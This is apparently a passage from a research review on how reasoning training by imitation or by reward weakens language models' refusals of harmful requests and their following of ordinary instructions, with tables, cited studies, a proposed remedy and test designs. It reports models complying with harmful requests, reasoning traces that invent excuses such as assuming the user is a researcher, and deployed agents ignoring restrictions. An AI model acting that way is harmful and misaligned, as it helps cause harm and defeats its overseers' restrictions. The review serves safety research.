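| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reward, mathematics (GRPO) | −0.04 | −8.8 points |
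| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reward, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | −0.09 | −20.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B chat | Copied reasoning (OpenThinker) | +0.60 | +15.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B chat | Copied reasoning (s1.1) | +1.05 | +34.3 points |

The average change is near zero because increases and decreases offset each other. The large decreases come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that had few safeguards to lose, since it gave harmful responses to 63% of the prompts in the largest set before any further training. The three rewarded chat models are a better test, and the harmful share rose in all of them. The loss of safety was small in the 32-billion-parameter model, whose harmful share in the largest set rose from 9.9% to 15.7% and whose score rose by 0.26, nearly five standard errors.

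The larger chat model worsened more than the smaller one, but one run of each isn't enough to show that size was the reason. The choice of algorithm seems to matter more than Cho and colleagues suggest. They compare only the scores, which differ by 0.05, while the shares of harmful responses differ by almost 12 percentage points. However, the GRPO model also came from another team's training run. The two classifiers give different results for the type of task. The code-trained model's score fell and the mathematics-trained model's rose, but both gave harmful responses slightly more often than before.

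Three of the models started from the same 32-billion-parameter chat model. Training with rewards raised its share of harmful responses by 4.0 points, while training two models to copy reasoning raised it by 15.2 and 34.3 points. The copying models also learned far more mathematics, which weakens the evidence that imitation is the more dangerous method. On a 2024 competition, the starting model scored 13.3%, the rewarded model 16.7%, and the copying models 60.0% and 53.3%. Training that hardly changes a model's mathematics probably won't change its refusals much. Rewards did raise the base model's competition score from 0.3% to 15.6% with little increase in harmful responses, but nobody had trained that model to refuse.

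### Harmful requests after training on written reasoning

Two months earlier, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) had found in *When Thinking Backfires* that models complied with harmful requests more often after fine-tuning on mathematics, and also when they reasoned before answering. The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on mathematics problems with worked solutions, then gave the models requests from HEx-PHI, a standard set of harmful prompts. They used GPT-4.1 to rate the responses from 1 to 5 and counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful.

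Fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, raised the harmful share by about 5 points on average. The rise was 14.2 points for Mixtral-8x7B, 11.3 for Mistral-7B, 8.7 for Qwen3-4B and 5.8 for Phi3.5-Mini, while the other four models changed by less than 1 point. Fine-tuning on bare arithmetic problems and fine-tuning on harder mathematics each raised the share by about 1 point on average. People wrote the GSM8K solutions, so the increased compliance can't have been transferred from a teacher model, as could happen in distillation.

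As a control, Yan and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same questions but had them copy text from the prompt instead of solving the problem. The harmful share fell by only 0.05 points, whereas it rose by 5.27 points with the reasoning data. They conclude that learning to reason caused the increase, not exposure to mathematical text. This is plausible, but copying is so easy for a language model that the control training may have hardly changed the model's weights.

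The style of reasoning in the training data also affected the harmful share. Yan and colleagues identified three habits they call effort-minimizing: looking for easy confirmation of a first answer, relying on shortcuts, and following only part of an instruction. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite a set of longer solutions to add or remove these habits. Training on the versions with the habits raised the harmful share in all eight models, by about 15 points on average. Training on the versions without them lowered it in five of the eight, although Mixtral's rose by 29 points. The two versions were similar in length, so long reasoning alone doesn't explain the difference.

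Turning on thinking mode, without any further training, raised the harmful share in four Qwen3 models from 7–15% to 14–23%. The share tripled in the 32-billion-parameter model. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) reports a similar effect in Qwen3-8B, whose safety score on prompts about deception fell from 0.90 to 0.71 with thinking on.

### Shared neurons and a proposed repair

Yan and colleagues propose that refusing and doing mathematics use some of the same neurons. When they switched off the neurons most closely associated with refusal, the harmful share rose by 13.3 points and accuracy in mathematics fell by 18.2 points. Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered the harmful share by 2.2 points and accuracy by 7.3. Fine-tuning on mathematics could therefore weaken refusals by repurposing these neurons.

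To track this during training, they measured how much the neurons' activity fell on harmful requests, $\delta_{\text{safe}}$, and how much it rose on mathematics, $\delta_{\text{math}}$, and combined the two:

$$\text{RAS} = \frac{2\,\delta_{\text{safe}}\,\delta_{\text{math}}}{\delta_{\text{safe}} + \delta_{\text{math}}}$$

The result is large only if both changes are large. Across eight checkpoints, it correlated at 0.89 with the rise in harmful responses for Qwen3-4B, but at only 0.30 for Phi3.5-Mini. Even 0.89 is modest evidence of causation, since two quantities that both grow during training will correlate whether or not one causes the other. The experiment with switched-off neurons is more convincing.

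*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026), a follow-up, suggests that the effect is less general than the first study implied. The researchers fine-tuned chat models on 10,000 examples of reasoning distilled from a DeepSeek model. The share of harmful responses rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 13.3% to 25.3% in Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 3 3B didn't meet the researchers' criterion, which requires safety to get worse while reasoning holds steady or improves. A model that gets worse at both doesn't meet it either, so these negative results don't all mean that safety survived. Ministral didn't give more harmful responses on HEx-PHI, though its reasoning got much worse.

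In the two affected models, a simple classifier could still use the models' internal activity to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, with 98% accuracy. A second classifier, trained to predict whether the model would refuse, did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models still recognise harm but no longer act on it.

Their remedy adds a penalty to the usual fine-tuning loss $L_{\text{CE}}$:

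$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \gamma\,\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell \in M} d_\ell^{\,2}$$

Here $M$ is a chosen set of the network's layers and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. For each layer $\ell$, $d_\ell$ measures how far fine-tuning has moved the model's internal activity along the direction that separates refusing from complying. With the penalty, the harmful share was 10.0% in the smaller model and 11.3% in the larger one, at or below each model's starting level.

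The penalty may have done fairly little harm to reasoning because the training had added little reasoning ability to lose. Without the penalty, the larger model's score on graduate-level science questions had risen only from 33.3% to 35.7%, and with the penalty it was 31.3%. The penalty also worked in that model partly by making it use extended thinking less often. The penalty still needs testing on a model that gains a lot from its reasoning training.

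### Imitated reasoning and rewarded outcomes

Yan and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues trained models on written solutions. The models that Cho and colleagues trained with rewards learned from their own attempts. These results are compatible if imitation and reward affect refusals differently, in which case the term "reasoning training" covers two causes.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) gives good reason to expect a difference. It compared the two methods across several tasks and model families and found that models forgot much less of what they already knew when trained with reinforcement learning. This was mainly because the model trained on its own outputs, rather than because of the divergence penalty that the reweighting formula depends on. A model's own correct solutions are already fairly probable under its current weights, so making them more probable takes smaller changes than learning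 to imitate text from another source.

The Olmo 3 checkpoints provide the closest thing to a test of reward alone. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (November 2026) reports how often the 7-billion-parameter models gave unsafe answers on the SORRY-Bench benchmark. The base model's rate was 39.0%. After reinforcement learning directly from that base, the rate was 35.1% for the mathematics run and 25.7% for the code run, so rewarding right answers did not increase harmful compliance in either run.

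Other rewards had larger effects. Training on checkable instructions lowered the unsafe rate to 10.3%, although that reward does not measure harm. Perhaps the model learned to satisfy the form of a request without providing much substance. The run on general prompts raised the rate to 55.7%. If another language model graded those responses for quality, as in Olmo 3's main training, it may have scored full answers above refusals. The choice of reward can evidently matter more than whether the method is reinforcement learning. Similarly, when Jia and colleagues rewarded a distilled reasoning model for safe responses, it became safer and also slightly better at competition mathematics.

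In the full Olmo pipeline, the reasoning model already had a higher unsafe rate than the chat model after supervised fine-tuning, at 8.9% compared with 3.0%. Preference optimization raised both rates and reinforcement learning then lowered them, leaving final rates of 7.6% for the reasoning model and 3.9% for the chat model. This fits the idea that imitation causes more of the problem, but the two models' fine-tuning examples also differed in ways other than reasoning.

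The strongest counter-evidence comes from *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025), which tested reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on 313 harmful requests. The reasoning models complied 60–95% of the time, while the models they were built from complied less than 5% of the time. Two of the reasoning models are listed as trained only by reinforcement learning, and they also complied more than their starting models. However, one of the two, a Nemotron model, started from a DeepSeek distilled model, so it had already been trained by imitation. The other, UniReason, was built on Qwen3-14B and is the more serious exception, though evidence from a single model is not conclusive.

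Comparing a model with the wrong starting model can also exaggerate the damage. Jia and colleagues report a safety score of 0.35 on deception prompts for DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 0.91 for the Qwen2.5-7B chat model. But DeepSeek built the distilled model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had few safeguards in Cho and colleagues' tests, so much of the gap may have existed before distillation.

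A fair test would start with one chat model that reliably refuses harmful requests, and train three copies on the same problems until they reach the same score in mathematics. The first would learn from rewards, the second from another model's solutions, and the third from its own correct attempts. If the third copy still refused as reliably as the first, the source of the text would explain why the second refused less. If the third refused as little as the second, rewards would be preserving refusals in some way that training on the model's own text doesn't.

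### Ordinary instructions in mathematics problems

A model that complies with a harmful request does what the user asked, but the models tested in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) often failed to follow ordinary instructions. The paper uses 420 problems, ranging from grade-school to competition mathematics, and attaches one, two or three instructions to each, such as answering in Chinese, using no capital letters, avoiding commas or ending with an exact phrase. A program checks each instruction, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. "Hard accuracy" is the share of problems on which the model follows every instruction, whether or not its mathematics is right.

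Even the best of the 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, followed every instruction on only 50.7% of the problems, a measure called hard accuracy. Within a family, larger models usually did better. For DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models, hard accuracy rose from 17.1% at 1.5 billion parameters to 42.6% at 32 billion. For Qwen3, it rose from 27.9% at 0.6 billion to 50.7% at 14 billion, with a dip at 8 billion, then fell to 43.8% at 32 billion. With 420 problems, each of the higher figures has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so both drops may be partly noise. But size didn't make up for differences between families. Qwen3-4B scored 44.1%, more than a distilled Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

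To isolate the effect of training, Fu and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5 models on mathematics with imitation, with reinforcement learning, and with both in sequence.

| Starting model | Before | Imitation | Imitation, then reward | Reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0% | 7.9% | 7.9% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0% | 7.9% | 7.6% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3% | 7.9% | 7.1% | 8.3% |
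| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8% | 8.1% | 8.6% | 7.9% |

Every kind of training reduced hard accuracy in every model, but only the changes in Qwen2.5-7B are clearly larger than the sampling error. In that model, imitation halved hard accuracy and reward reduced it less, which resembles the pattern for harmful requests. Adding a small reward for putting the reasoning between the right markers brought hard accuracy under reward-only training back up to 14.5%. All four models followed few instructions to begin with, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much a good chat model would lose.

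The evidence on the length of reasoning is stronger. Models followed fewer instructions when they reasoned for longer, though harder problems could explain both. To test the effect of length directly, Fu and colleagues continued reinforcement learning on a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model with different caps on response length. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, hard accuracy rose from 17.1% to 19.1%, while the model's average mathematics score fell from 36.1% to 28.7%. With a cap of 8,000 tokens, hard accuracy fell to 14.3% and the mathematics score rose to 39.8%. Forcing the model to keep thinking by adding the word "Wait" also reduced the share of instructions it followed.

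Repeating the instructions at the end of the reasoning had the largest effect. Qwen3-32B's hard accuracy rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, but its correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The repetition added no new information, so the model had evidently lost track of some instructions.

### Whether current models still have the problem

Results from 2026 suggest that thinking makes less difference to ordinary instructions than Fu and colleagues' work implies. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) tested nine Qwen3 and Hunyuan models on IFEval, a set of 541 mostly non-mathematical prompts with checkable instructions. The study measured the share of prompts on which a model followed every instruction. Turning thinking on lowered this share by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points for the Qwen3 models, with no steady trend by size, and raised it by up to 3.3 points for the Hunyuan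 models.

The average changes were small, but between 10% and 24% of prompts switched between pass and fail. Thinking helped with instructions that require planning the whole response, such as reaching a word count. It hurt with instructions about exact form, such as avoiding commas, which a single slip can break. Senthil Kumar sorted the instructions into these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the pattern in Qwen3 is weak evidence by itself. But it also held in all four Hunyuan models, which gained 11 to 20 points on planning and lost 5 to 10 on exact form.

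Longer final answers explain part of the loss, because they are more likely to contain a stray comma. In Qwen3, the loss on exact form was 8.5 points overall but only about 2 when the two answers were similar in length.

The newer Qwen3.6-27B shows a similar weakness on *SyntaxBench* (2026), a related test of operations on individual characters. Given one worked example, it scored 0.90 without thinking and 0.82 with it. Gemma 4 31B did about equally well either way. So at least some open models still had the problem in late 2026, but it was neither universal nor very large. These studies don't cover the leading commercial models, and they compare models with thinking on and off, so they can't show what reasoning training did to the weights.

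### Values, forgetting or attention

If a model uses a comma after being told not to, that is little evidence that its values are different. The best explanation for failures to follow ordinary instructions is that the task takes up the model's attention, since repeating the instruction greatly improves compliance.

Compliance with harmful requests is harder to explain. Simple forgetting is an unlikely cause, because the models in *Self-Jailbreaking* could still classify the requests as unsafe with 95–99% accuracy. Yong and Bach found that the models' reasoning often included excuses for complying. For example, it would identify a request as illegal and then assume, without evidence, that the user was a researcher or was writing fiction. When the researchers replaced such a sentence with one that made no excuse, the internal shift toward compliance disappeared. However, these excuses appeared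 in only 20–60% of the harmful responses, so they don't fully explain the compliance.

A model may still know what is harmful but have lost the habit of refusing. Adding just 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety to the 1,000 examples used to train s1.1-7B cut its compliance with harmful requests from 80.2% to 4.9%. Because so few examples were enough, a weakened habit seems more likely than a new set of values, but the same fine-tuning might also suppress a real change in values.

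One experiment could help separate the explanations. Researchers would let a reasoning model think about a harmful request, then repeat the request word for word, without comment, just before the final answer. If refusals returned, the model had probably lost track of the request. If they didn't, the researchers could show the model another assistant complying with the same request and ask whether it should have. If the model condemned the other assistant but still complied itself, it had probably lost a habit of refusing. If it defended the other assistant across many wordings, without being asked to justify itself, that would be better evidence that its values had changed. The chat model it was trained from should take the same tests, since that model may also judge others more strictly than itself.

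Incidents with deployed agents can't replace such experiments. When an agent ignores a restriction, the company has usually changed its pretraining, fine-tuning, rewards and tools since the previous model, and nobody has run that earlier model on the same task. The number of known incidents also depends on how often people notice them and how much work the agents do.
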